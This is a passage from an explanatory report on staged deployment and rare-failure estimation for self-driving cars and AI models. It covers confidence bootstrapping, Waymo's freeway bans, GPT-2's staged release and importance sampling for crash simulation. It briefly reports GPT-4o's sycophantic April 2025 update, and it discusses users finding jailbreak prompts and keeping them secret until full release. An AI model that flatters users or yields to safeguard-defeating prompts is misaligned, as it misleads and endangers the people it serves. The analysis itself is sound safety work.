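Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses whichever value makes R smallest. That value is intermediate, because a system with a very high q would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a very low q would probably survive the next period too. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that spreading the probability over many values of q can't give an R below this minimum, so the result is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. The minimum depends only on P and on the ratio of future use to past use,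 m/n, which Bishop and colleagues call k.

They calculated how much prior confidence different steps require:

| Next period, as a multiple of all safe use so far (k) | P needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who starts out only 50% confident that the system is free of dangerous faults can be 95% confident that the next step will be safe, if that step is no more than a fifth as long as the safe use so far. If the step is 100 times as long as the safe use so far, the assessor must start out almost as confident as they want to end up, so the safe use adds almost nothing.

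Bishop and colleagues consider a small test fleet in which each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. The decision maker is 80% confident that the cars cause at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. Over the first 100 vehicle-months (one car driving for one month), that rate adds about 1% to the risk, so they treat it as zero and set P = 0.8. The decision maker wants a 90% chance of no mishap in each step, for which the table gives k = 3.

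One car drives for a month without a mishap. The worst q is one that would have given a faulty car about a 61% chance of surviving that month, and therefore a 0.61^4 ≈ 14% chance of surviving four. Putting these into the formula gives

R ≈ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.61) ≈ 0.90.

Three cars can therefore drive in the second month. If they also drive safely, the record is 4 vehicle-months long and supports 12 more, which is enough for nine cars in the third month. After that, the record is 13 vehicle-months long and supports another 39 vehicle-months, or about 4.3 months with the same nine cars.

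The formula can't justify the first month, because there is no past use to extend. The decision maker can say only that the chance of no mishap that month is at least about 80%, so something else, such as a trained driver behind the wheel, has to make the risk acceptable. The 10% risks don't keep adding up from step to step, however. If there really is an 80% chance that the cars are sound, the total risk over all the steps can't exceed about 20%.

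A fleet can be trusted for less time if it is growing. With k = 5, a fleet of constant size that has been safe for one year can be trusted for another five. If new cars join at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, and the multiplier in calendar time falls from k to √(k + 1) − 1, or about 1.45, whatever that rate is. If the company doubles production after five safe years, the period it can rely on drops at once from 7.2 years to 5.8.

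The method works best for a vehicle with a simple job in a closed environment, such as a truck in a mine, where the safety system could plausibly have no dangerous faults. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues recommend it only in the early period. A single accident destroys all the confidence built up so far. That is a sensible response to an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres, but even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have an accident.

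Past and future use also have to come from the same mix of conditions, so a car's safe record in summer isn't enough to justify deploying it in winter. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats the two seasons as different distributions over traffic scenarios, and suggests comparing those distributions to decide how confident to be that the car is at least as safe in the new season. A rollout committee can then debate specific differences between the seasons instead of relying on a general feeling that winter is worse, but it still has to judge how the car handles each scenario.

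The assistant in the running example would probably fail at the first stage, since it has a 63% chance of a serious failure on its first day at 1% of traffic. Confidence bootstrapping suits only failures that a developer has good reason to think will never happen, such as an agent sending money when a separate program blocks every payment. Suppose the developer is 80% confident that a given kind of failure happens at most once in a billion messages. Treating that rate as zero is accurate enough for about 10 million messages, by the standard Bishop and colleagues use for their test fleet. The assistant handles that many messages in one day at 1% of traffic, while their cars take 100 vehicle-months to reach the equivalent point.

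### Deploying in order to learn

Staged rollouts put the public at some risk in exchange for evidence and faster improvement. The best-known argument that this can be worth it is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the study of test miles, and David Groves. They modelled American road deaths over several decades in 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them:

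| | Early introduction | Waiting until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety compared with human drivers | 10% better at first, about 90% better by 2035 | nearly perfect from the start |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In every scenario, early introduction saved more lives in the long run, and in most it saved more in the short run as well.

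The size of the difference depends heavily on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves assume that cars get better by driving more miles on more kinds of road, so in the early scenario they become 90% safer than human drivers in 2035, five years before the delayed cars go on sale. If developers could learn nearly as much from supervised test drives and simulation, the wait for nearly perfect cars would be shorter and lead to fewer deaths.

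The early scenario also takes for granted that the first cars really are 10% safer than people. By Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, showing so small an advantage in fatal crashes would take tens of billions of miles. A regulator who approved the cars in 2020 would have had to take the advantage on trust. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. She also thought the best time to introduce the cars was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, since public anger over one crash could halt the whole industry. (Her spouse was then president of Nuro, a company working on automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the study.)

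In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Wagner point out that Kalra and Groves assumed perfect knowledge of a car's safety at launch. In practice, they argue, a developer will have a reasonable expectation that the car is safe enough, but with wide error bars that only large-scale use can narrow. In their example, a developer collects 100 million miles of road data and drives 10 million test miles. A hazard that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the road data and a 90% chance of being absent from the test drives. There may be many such hazards, and together they could cause deaths more often than once in 100 million miles.

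Koopman and Wagner would still allow deployment, on four conditions. The developer must:

- test, simulate and analyse the car as far as is reasonably practicable, with results that support an expectation of acceptable safety
- follow established engineering standards wherever they exist, even though good practice for machine learning is still developing
- monitor the cars in service, including near misses, and fix problems without waiting for people to die
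- have a strong safety culture, so that it acts on what the monitoring finds

They reject the argument that a developer can launch a weaker product because later updates will fix it. A developer who can't meet the monitoring condition should not rely on an uncertain estimate.

The conditions are sensible, but Koopman and Wagner don't give numbers for how wide the error bars may be at launch or how quickly they must shrink. Outsiders can also check a company's test mileage much more easily than its safety culture, and companies have reasons to overstate their readiness. Koopman told Congress in 2023 (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*) that there were significant incentives to cut corners on safety at the expense of other road users.

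By then he had also become more critical of rollouts based on counting miles. His talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) argued that using early crash-free testing to justify more testing exposes the public to undue risk, and that the phased release of updates has the same flaw. The slides for *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) said more bluntly that driverless "safety testing" is itself unsafe. He proposed bootstrapping on the safety case instead, which is the structured argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Under that approach, a month without crashes would not be enough to justify wider service if the cars had repeatedly misread temporary road signs, because the argument for their safety presumably assumes that they can read them.

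Koopman's objection is partly compatible with the mathematics of Bishop and colleagues. Their formula does control the risk of each step if P is right. But Koopman worries about developers who can't justify P and use a clean record as a substitute, and the formula doesn't protect against that.

Early deployment also puts people at risk who, unlike a robotaxi's passengers, did not choose to take part. A cyclist riding alongside is one of them, and gains little from the company's data. Defenders of early deployment can reply that cyclists never consented to drunk or tired human drivers either, and that delay kills people who had no say in the decision. That reply is strong if the RAND estimates are roughly right, but it concerns total deaths, which could fall even as pedestrian deaths rise. In slides from a talk, Koopman (2024) asks companies to avoid transferring risk to vulnerable groups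 as well as to drive without negligence. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly calls for companies to deal with "risk hot-spots", such as robotaxis that block fire engines or pass stopped school buses. A rollout can take account of this fairly easily by including separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and emergency crews in its stopping rule. These limits don't provide consent, but they prevent gains in passenger safety from offsetting pedestrian injuries in the company's figures.

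### Waymo's freeway service

Vehicle companies widen exposure in several ways at once. They add cities one at a time, start on some types of road before others, and may leave heavy rain or snow until later. They also begin with a trained person behind the wheel, whom they remove only when they think the car can drive alone. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, starts with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By November 2026 it was running driverless rides in about 15 American cities, but it used freeways in only five markets: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

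Waymo has had to reverse the freeway step twice. In May 2026, it stopped freeway rides after its cars entered closed construction zones. A federal recall report in June described more than a dozen such incidents, and the company resumed the rides later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The second reversal followed incidents in November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

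California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The ban became public on 17 November, when Waymo said it had also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department acted because the incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and the fixes that followed incidents on 18 May. Before it lifts the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but it has not said how much proof it needs.

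The signal in this case was a repeated dangerous error. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided on Route 101, and it described the episodes as largely isolated. It also reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. That record can be sound and the department's decision still reasonable. Construction closures make up a small part of all driving, so a car that handles them badly can still have an excellent average, but that average doesn't protect a worker standing in a closed lane. Koopman makes the same point about negligence in his slides, writing that "'Safe' drivers don't get free passes to run red lights".

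Limiting freeways to five markets kept the problem smaller than it might have been. City rides continued during the pause, and Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it could still learn from the type of road where the problem occurred. Waymo's rule for deciding when to expand looks weaker. It had made repairs after May and presumably judged them good enough, but the cars made the same kind of mistake again within months. The strength of the evidence for such a repair depends on how many construction closures the cars have met since, and ordinary freeway miles add little to that number.

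### Staged releases of AI models

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The model continued any text a user gave it, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. In February OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and studied how well people and software could recognise the model's writing. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

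Each step released a more capable model without limiting the number of users, since anyone could download each version. OpenAI could have stopped at any point, but it could not have withdrawn the versions it had already released. Each larger model was also a new system, so months without known misuse of the smaller one were only indirect evidence about it. Waiting also became less useful over time. In August, two computer science graduates published their own model of about the same size as the one OpenAI was still holding back.

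A developer can reverse an update to a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had passed OpenAI's usual evaluations and a live comparison in which a small share of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers. The rollout finished on 25 April. Complaints grew over the weekend, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

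Sycophancy was common in the new version, so the live comparison had more than enough exposure to reveal it. But the failure raised the ratings OpenAI was watching, because people often enjoy flattery. In the formula for detection time, d was close to zero, and a comparison ten times as large would have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good. A developer that knows what to look for can also check for such a change before release by replaying old conversations with the new model.

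In 2026, developers put some of their most capable models through much narrower first stages. In April, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It first gave access to selected organisations, including companies that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. These repairs make the limited stage useful even if it produces no statistics. But a clean record during this stage is weak evidence of how often the public would misuse the model, because security teams with contracts and reputations to protect use it differently from criminals.

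Developers also use new models internally before releasing them. Employees can describe a strange failure in detail to the people who built the model, and the developer can often inspect the complete logs. But employees mostly want help with programming and research, so they won't ask the questions that a frightened patient or a lonely teenager would. A few hundred engineers running thousands of agents can still generate a great deal of exposure, and those agents may have access to the company's code and computers that no customer would get. Limiting a model to staff reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but does much less to limit the damage the model could do by itself.

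### What differs from cars

A robotaxi company needs vehicles, depots and permits in each new city, so its exposure can't grow a hundredfold overnight. An AI developer can go from releasing a system to 1% of users to releasing it to all of them, in every country, by changing a setting. The formulas for staged rollouts apply equally to both, but only the robotaxi company has physical limits that slow it down if it ignores the formulas.

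An AI developer's first stage can be more representative of later use than a robotaxi company's. A randomly chosen 1% of ChatGPT's users would include people writing in dozens of languages about almost everything, whereas a robotaxi's first city has one climate and one set of road habits. The 1% would also include some of the most vulnerable users from the first day. A developer can protect people by excluding children or medical questions, as a car company might begin in good weather, but then the stage provides no evidence about them.

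Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, it can no longer follow the last of the four rules. People can copy the weights within hours, and some will retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer can't withdraw the model or force anyone to install a corrected version, and it may never learn how people are using it. It can offer the model through its own service first and publish the weights only after a long enough trial. That trial will mostly test the model with its safeguards in place, so the developer also has to test versions without them before publishing.

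The users of an AI model may also be looking for its weaknesses. Few people search for a road layout that will make a robotaxi crash, but many search for prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, and once one of them finds such a prompt, the rest can copy it. Suppose that one user in 50 million has the skill and patience to find one, and that the chatbot has 1 billion users. A stage with 1% of them has only an 18% chance of including at least one such person, while full release will include about 20. Attackers who find a prompt early also have a reason to keep it secret until everyone has the model, since using it during the first stage would give the developer a chance to fix the weakness. The developer can improve the odds of learning about such prompts early by inviting skilled attackers into the first stage and paying them for what they find.

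## Simulating rare crashes for automated vehicles

In a staged rollout, every failure that adds to the evidence affects members of the public. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and engineers can run simulations continuously on as many processors as they can afford. They can also make dangerous situations far more common than on real roads, provided they correct for this when they calculate the crash rate.

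### The cost of plain sampling

Each run of a traffic simulation depends on many random inputs: where the other vehicles start, how fast they travel, how their drivers behave, perhaps the weather. Write X for all of these together and P0 for the distribution they follow in ordinary traffic. Engineers also need a measure of safety, f(X), that is low when a run was dangerous. A common choice is the shortest time to collision during the run, meaning the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both carried on as they were. The aim is to estimate the probability that this measure falls to some threshold γ or below:

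p = P0(f(X) ≤ γ).

The simplest method, plain sampling, is to simulate n runs of ordinary traffic and report the fraction that were dangerous. As a proportion of p, the standard error of that fraction is √((1 − p)/(np)). To bring it down to ε, an engineer needs

n ≈ 1/(pε²).

If p is one in a million and the engineer wants a relative error of 10%, the engineer needs n = 100 million runs. Only about 100 of them will be dangerous. As with Kalra and Paddock's test miles, the precision depends on the number of failures, so the rest of the runs add little to it.

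Fast computers don't remove the problem. Suppose each run covers two minutes of driving and the simulator works 30 times faster than real time. One processor would then need more than 12 years for 100 million runs, and the developer would have to start again after every software update.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the engineer draws runs from a different distribution, Q, in which dangerous situations are common. Each dangerous run then counts as

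w(x) = P0(x)/Q(x)

instead of 1. The estimate of p is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a car crashes only when the vehicle ahead brakes very hard. This happens on 1 trip in 10,000, and when it does, the car fails to stop in time once in 100. The crash probability is therefore one in a million per trip. The engineer changes the simulation so that the vehicle ahead brakes very hard in half the runs, which gives each of those runs a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 will include hard braking and about 100 will end in a crash. The estimate is

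100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001,

which is correct, and its relative error is the same 10% that plain sampling needs 100 million runs to achieve.

The ideal Q would produce only dangerous runs, in the same proportions as ordinary traffic does. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. But O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing p, so engineers have to approximate it.

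### The cross-entropy method and subset simulation

In the example, the engineer knew to look at hard braking. The cross-entropy method is a way to search for a good Q when nobody knows which situations will defeat the car:

1. Choose a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, and start with the parameters that match ordinary traffic.
2. Simulate a few thousand runs and rank them by f.
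3. Keep the most dangerous runs, say the worst 1%, and use the highest f among them as a temporary threshold. If that is already below γ, use γ instead.
4. Weight the kept runs as in importance sampling, so that those likelier in ordinary traffic count for more, and shift the parameters towards the distribution that fits them best.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.
6. Draw fresh runs from the best distribution found, and calculate the weighted estimate from those.

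Step 4 uses cross-entropy to measure fit. The temporary thresholds matter because the first few thousand runs will probably include no crashes, though some will come closer to one than others.

Subset simulation also approaches the crash through intermediate thresholds, but multiplies probabilities instead of reweighting runs. With thresholds γ1 > γ2 > … > γ,

p = P(f ≤ γ1) × P(f ≤ γ2 | f ≤ γ1) × … × P(f ≤ γ | f ≤ γK−1).

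A probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, which is easy to estimate. If the runs at each step were independent, about 5,400 runs per step, or 32,400 in all, would give a relative error of 10%.

In practice the runs aren't independent. To get runs in which the time to collision is already below, say, two seconds, the engineer slightly alters a run that meets this condition and normally keeps the result only if it still does. Successive runs therefore resemble each other, and the engineer needs more of them than if they were independent. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) said they knew of no proof that the method stays efficient once it includes this step.

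Both methods also work on language models, and a related idea, extrapolating from near misses to accidents, works on real traffic records.

### A test on a simulated highway

O'Kelly and colleagues tried the cross-entropy method on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, which they rebuilt in a simulator with realistic images. The car under test shared the road with five simulated human drivers, modelled on video of real traffic on the highway. The researchers trained one neural network to generate driving actions and another to tell those actions from real ones, rewarding the first whenever the second failed. They repeated the training several times so that P0 would cover a range of driving styles. The random inputs were the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, plus 404 numbers that set how the other drivers behaved.

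For a car that relied mainly on lidar (laser range-finding), they compared the method with plain sampling. The table gives dangerous runs per million, with standard errors:

| Time to collision at or below | Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 seconds | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
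| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At 0.14 seconds, plain sampling would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match the precision of the cross-entropy method. At 0.20 seconds, where dangerous runs are more common, the method brought no gain. With a second car, which steered from camera images, the method produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues put the overall speed-up at 2 to 20 times.

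That figure excludes the runs needed to find a good distribution. For the first car, this search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each, five times as many runs as the estimate itself. For the second car, the search took 20,000 runs and the estimate took 50,000.

Engineers can also learn from the final distribution. On Interstate 80, it placed vehicles close around the car under test and raised the speed of those behind it by 20%. It also produced many sideswipes, partly because the researchers measured time to collision from the centre of the car, so side impacts scored as more dangerous than head-on or rear-end ones. The choice of f therefore affects which crashes the search finds.

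### The curse of rarity

A simulation of six vehicles on two kilometres of highway covers a small part of what a car has to handle, and importance sampling gets harder as the simulation grows. A run's weight is the product of one factor for each random choice in it. If Q doubles the probability of each of 20 choices, the weight is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. A few runs with choices that Q favours less can then have enormous weights and dominate the estimate. Partly for this reason, O'Kelly and colleagues had to restrict how far their search could move from ordinary traffic.

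This is a form of the curse of dimensionality: as the number of variables grows, the number of possible situations grows so fast that any practical amount of data covers them only thinly. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that automated driving also has a separate problem, which is that even in a simple environment, nearly all the data contain no information about crashes. A neural network learns by using data to estimate which changes to its parameters would improve its results. If only one example in a million is relevant to safety, random variation in the others will outweigh its effect on that estimate.

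Deep learning can handle many variables, but it needs plenty of informative examples, which are scarce when crashes are rare. Importance sampling is suited to rare events but struggles with many variables, so according to Liu and Feng, most earlier tests based on it covered only short scenes with a few vehicles. They suggest training a network only on the data that matter. These must include near misses as well as crashes, because the network also has to learn from cases where the car avoided a crash.

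### Traffic that is mostly ordinary

Importance sampling is easier to manage when it is applied to very few variables. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, noted that about 91.5% of fatal injuries in American road crashes in 2018 came from crashes involving only one or two vehicles. In their simulation, nearly all vehicles behave ordinarily nearly all the time. At a critical moment, one vehicle is much more likely than in real traffic to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and only its choice at that moment needs a weight other than 1.

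To pick the vehicle, the simulation considers each move that each nearby vehicle could make and multiplies the probability that a real driver would make it by the probability that it would cause a crash with the car under test. It then adds up the products for each vehicle and selects the vehicle with the highest total. Because the testers treat the car under test as a black box, they estimate the crash probability with a stand-in model of how a car would react. A poor stand-in makes the test slower, but the weights still correct the estimate as long as every move that could cause a crash remains possible in the simulation.

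*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to decide when to make these moves. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and the paper's "dense" version discards every moment when there was no prospect of a crash. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining 0.7%, but learned nothing useful when trained on all the data.

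They then compared the two kinds of traffic on a simulated two-lane highway, in runs of 400 metres:

| | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a crash, before weighting | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 312 |
| Runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

Adversarial traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common but sped up the estimate only about 2,100 times, because the crashes had unequal weights and so each added less information than a crash in ordinary traffic would. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also tested a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. Shuo Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the approach could also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems.

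### The 2026 Behavioral Safety Assessment

The same research group has since designed a safety assessment that an outside body could carry out without access to a car's software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, divide the assessment into two tests. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test for people and covers basic skills at several levels of difficulty. The Driving Intelligence Test estimates the crash rate on whole trips through adversarial traffic.

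For each skill, the assessors build test cases from recorded driving. To test how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in, they extracted 11,701 real examples and described each by the gap between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds. They calculated how hard the car would have to brake and compared that with how hard people brake in the same situation. They leave out trivial and impossible cases and choose more of the difficult ones. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

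A car that passes every case of a skill gets a certificate at a stated level of confidence, such as 95%. That confidence depends on assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that probably performs worse than commercial systems. In simulation, it passed 6 of the 14 skills. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. These collision rates don't show how often the software would crash on the road, because the assessors chose the cases to cover a range of difficulty, not to match their frequency in traffic.

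The Driving Intelligence Test does estimate that frequency. Over about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, Autoware.Universe had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles. Plain sampling would also have worked for software that crashes this often, since about 33,000 simulated miles would give a relative error of 10%. The method is more useful for safer cars, because at the human crash rate plain sampling would need about 33 million miles for the same error.

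The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, the software sometimes replanned its path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. The car could therefore pass one case and fail a very similar one, contrary to the assumption behind the certificates. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. The car also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a vehicle facing a red light, because the software ignored traffic lights when predicting what others would do.

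On a real track, the researchers tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. The car faced five cases in which a dummy car turned left across its path and five in which a dummy child crossed away from a crosswalk, and it passed all ten. If these had been random draws from such situations, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Liu and colleagues present these tests only to show that the procedure works with real vehicles. They also drove a Lincoln running Autoware.Universe among virtual traffic, where it crashed in ways consistent with the simulation, for example by braking too late for a car that ran a red light.

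### Errors in the traffic model

All of these methods estimate the crash rate in the simulated traffic, whether or not it resembles real traffic. If hard braking in the earlier example really happens on 3 trips in 10,000 instead of 1, the true crash rate is three in a million. Importance sampling will still give an estimate of one in a million, with a reported relative error of 10%. More runs won't correct this, because they only make the estimate of the simulated rate more precise.

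Rare behaviour is the hardest part of traffic to model. Liu and Feng note that when a dangerous move has a probability of around one in a million, even a tiny absolute error in that probability can matter greatly. Recorded traffic also shows how people drive around other people. If they drive differently around a robotaxi, perhaps cutting in because they expect it to yield, a model based on those recordings will not capture the difference.

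Researchers check simulated traffic against several kinds of real data. In 2021, Feng and colleagues simulated about 20,000 kilometres of highway driving and found that the simulated speeds and gaps between vehicles closely matched their recordings, while two standard models of driver behaviour produced unnatural distributions. This comparison is a useful check on ordinary driving but provides little evidence about crashes, since simulated traffic can have realistic gaps and still contain too few drivers who look away at the wrong moment.

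The 2026 assessment goes further by comparing simulated crashes with real ones. Its simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data, with a similar mix of crash types. The simulated drivers crash because they sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle. Liu and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of these errors until the mix of crashes matched the real statistics, so part of the agreement is built in. A stronger check would be to calibrate the simulation on one city's crashes and test whether it predicts another's.

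Even with the right crash rate, simulated crashes can be unrealistic. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, compared simulated crashes with reconstructions of real ones. Real drivers mostly brake in the last seconds before an impact, but in two existing programs for generating crashes, the other vehicles mostly kept accelerating towards the car under test. A car that fails to avoid such a vehicle may still do well against a distracted driver who brakes late. Peng and colleagues built a generator, CrashSim, that uses real crash data as a guide, and its crashes look more like real ones in timing, braking and type. This, too, is partly to be expected, because CrashSim starts from such data.

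The car in the simulation can also differ from the one on the road. The Driving Intelligence Test bypassed perception and gave the software the true positions of everything around the car. The resulting crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by the car failing to see something.

### Crashes that the sampling distribution misses

A poor choice of Q can give a misleading estimate even with a perfect traffic model. Suppose the car in the earlier example has a second fault, unrelated to braking, that sometimes makes it fail to see a pale trailer against a bright sky. This fault causes three crashes per million trips, so the true crash rate is now four per million. Of the 20,000 runs, about 10,000 have no hard braking, and there is a 97% chance that none of these includes a trailer crash. If none does, the engineer will report one crash per million trips, with an apparent error of 10%.

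In the other 3% of cases, a trailer crash does occur. Its weight is about 2, compared with 0.0002 for a braking crash, so it raises the estimate from one in a million to about 101 in a million. The method is unbiased because the average over many repetitions is the true rate, four in a million. But an engineer who does it once will almost certainly get a figure that is much too low or much too high. A low figure is more likely, and nothing in the results will show that it is wrong.

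Arief and colleagues proved this for a simple case with two separate failure regions and a Q centred on one of them. With any practical number of runs, the estimate settles near the probability of that region alone, and the apparent error stays small. They warn that the cross-entropy method and subset simulation carry the same risk, because both concentrate on the dangerous situations they have already found.

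The Interstate 80 results may show signs of this. At 0.19 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate for the first car was 1,080 per million, below the 1,330 from 1.3 million plain runs. For the camera-based car, one estimate was 190 per million, against 432 from plain sampling. Each gap is about 2.5 standard errors. These are the two widest gaps in eight comparisons, so chance may explain them, but a distribution that missed some kinds of dangerous run would also produce low estimates.

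Engineers can look for the problem by comparing the estimate with plain sampling wherever plain sampling is feasible. In the 2023 study, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million simulations of ordinary traffic as a benchmark. Comparing against this benchmark showed that one way of training their network led to estimates that were too low, and they changed the method. Once engineers have run the benchmark for a car, they don't need the faster method for that car. The faster method is useful when the same adversarial traffic works for other cars, as it did for a second simulated model in that study, though a new car may also have new faults.

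Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the crash rate instead of the rate itself. They train a classifier to draw a boundary wide enough to contain every failure, then calculate the probability that a situation falls inside it. Their guarantee holds only if any situation more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That is plausible when a vehicle cuts in at smaller gaps, but probably false for the roundabout fault, which needed particular positions.

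### Finding failures without their frequency

Many simulation tools search for crashes without estimating how often they would occur. O'Kelly and colleagues object that this gives engineers no basis for deciding which faults to fix first. If a search finds 1,000 crashes from hard braking and 10 involving pale trailers, the trailers may still be the greater danger on the road, because the counts depend on where the search looked. A search that finds no crashes doesn't give an upper bound on the crash rate either. Searching can still be very useful for repairing the car, and it needs a less accurate traffic model than estimating crash rates does, because a fault is worth fixing even if nobody knows its exact probability.

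Research on testing focuses mostly on such searches. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with 21 practitioners at a large car company to review methods for testing end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Of the 17 studies they selected, 16 were mainly about generating critical scenarios, and one of those 16 also estimated a failure probability, using subset simulation. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that the number of variables in realistic scenarios limited what the techniques could do.

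They generally preferred methods that used real driving data, and doubted some of the others. Changing individual pixels in a camera image may fool a neural network, but they questioned whether a real camera would ever record such an image. They were more interested in a study that put a specially designed pattern on a pedestrian's clothes. They had seen cars partly or completely miss pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background, a fault that would not show up in a test that bypasses perception.

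Another obstacle was that many of the company's scenarios were recordings that engineers couldn't easily modify. Several of the published methods also combined so many tools that adopting them would take a lot of work. When practitioners rated 12 open questions for importance and urgency, how to show that a simulator is credible scored 4.2 out of 5. Only two questions scored higher, both at 4.4. These were about testing end-to-end systems, and Song and colleagues chose them for the review. One was how to argue that testing is complete, and the review found only one relevant study. The practitioners liked that study's approach, which varies recorded situations to cover as many plausible ones as possible, but they had no agreed target for how much coverage is enough.

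## Estimating the probability of rare language model outputs

A driving simulator has to imitate other drivers, and any mistake in the imitation carries over into the estimated crash rate. A language model's developer can run the model itself instead of imitating it, and can calculate exactly how likely it is to give a particular answer to a query. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But the developer still has to estimate what people will ask, either from a sample of queries or by guessing.

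### Rare queries and rare outputs

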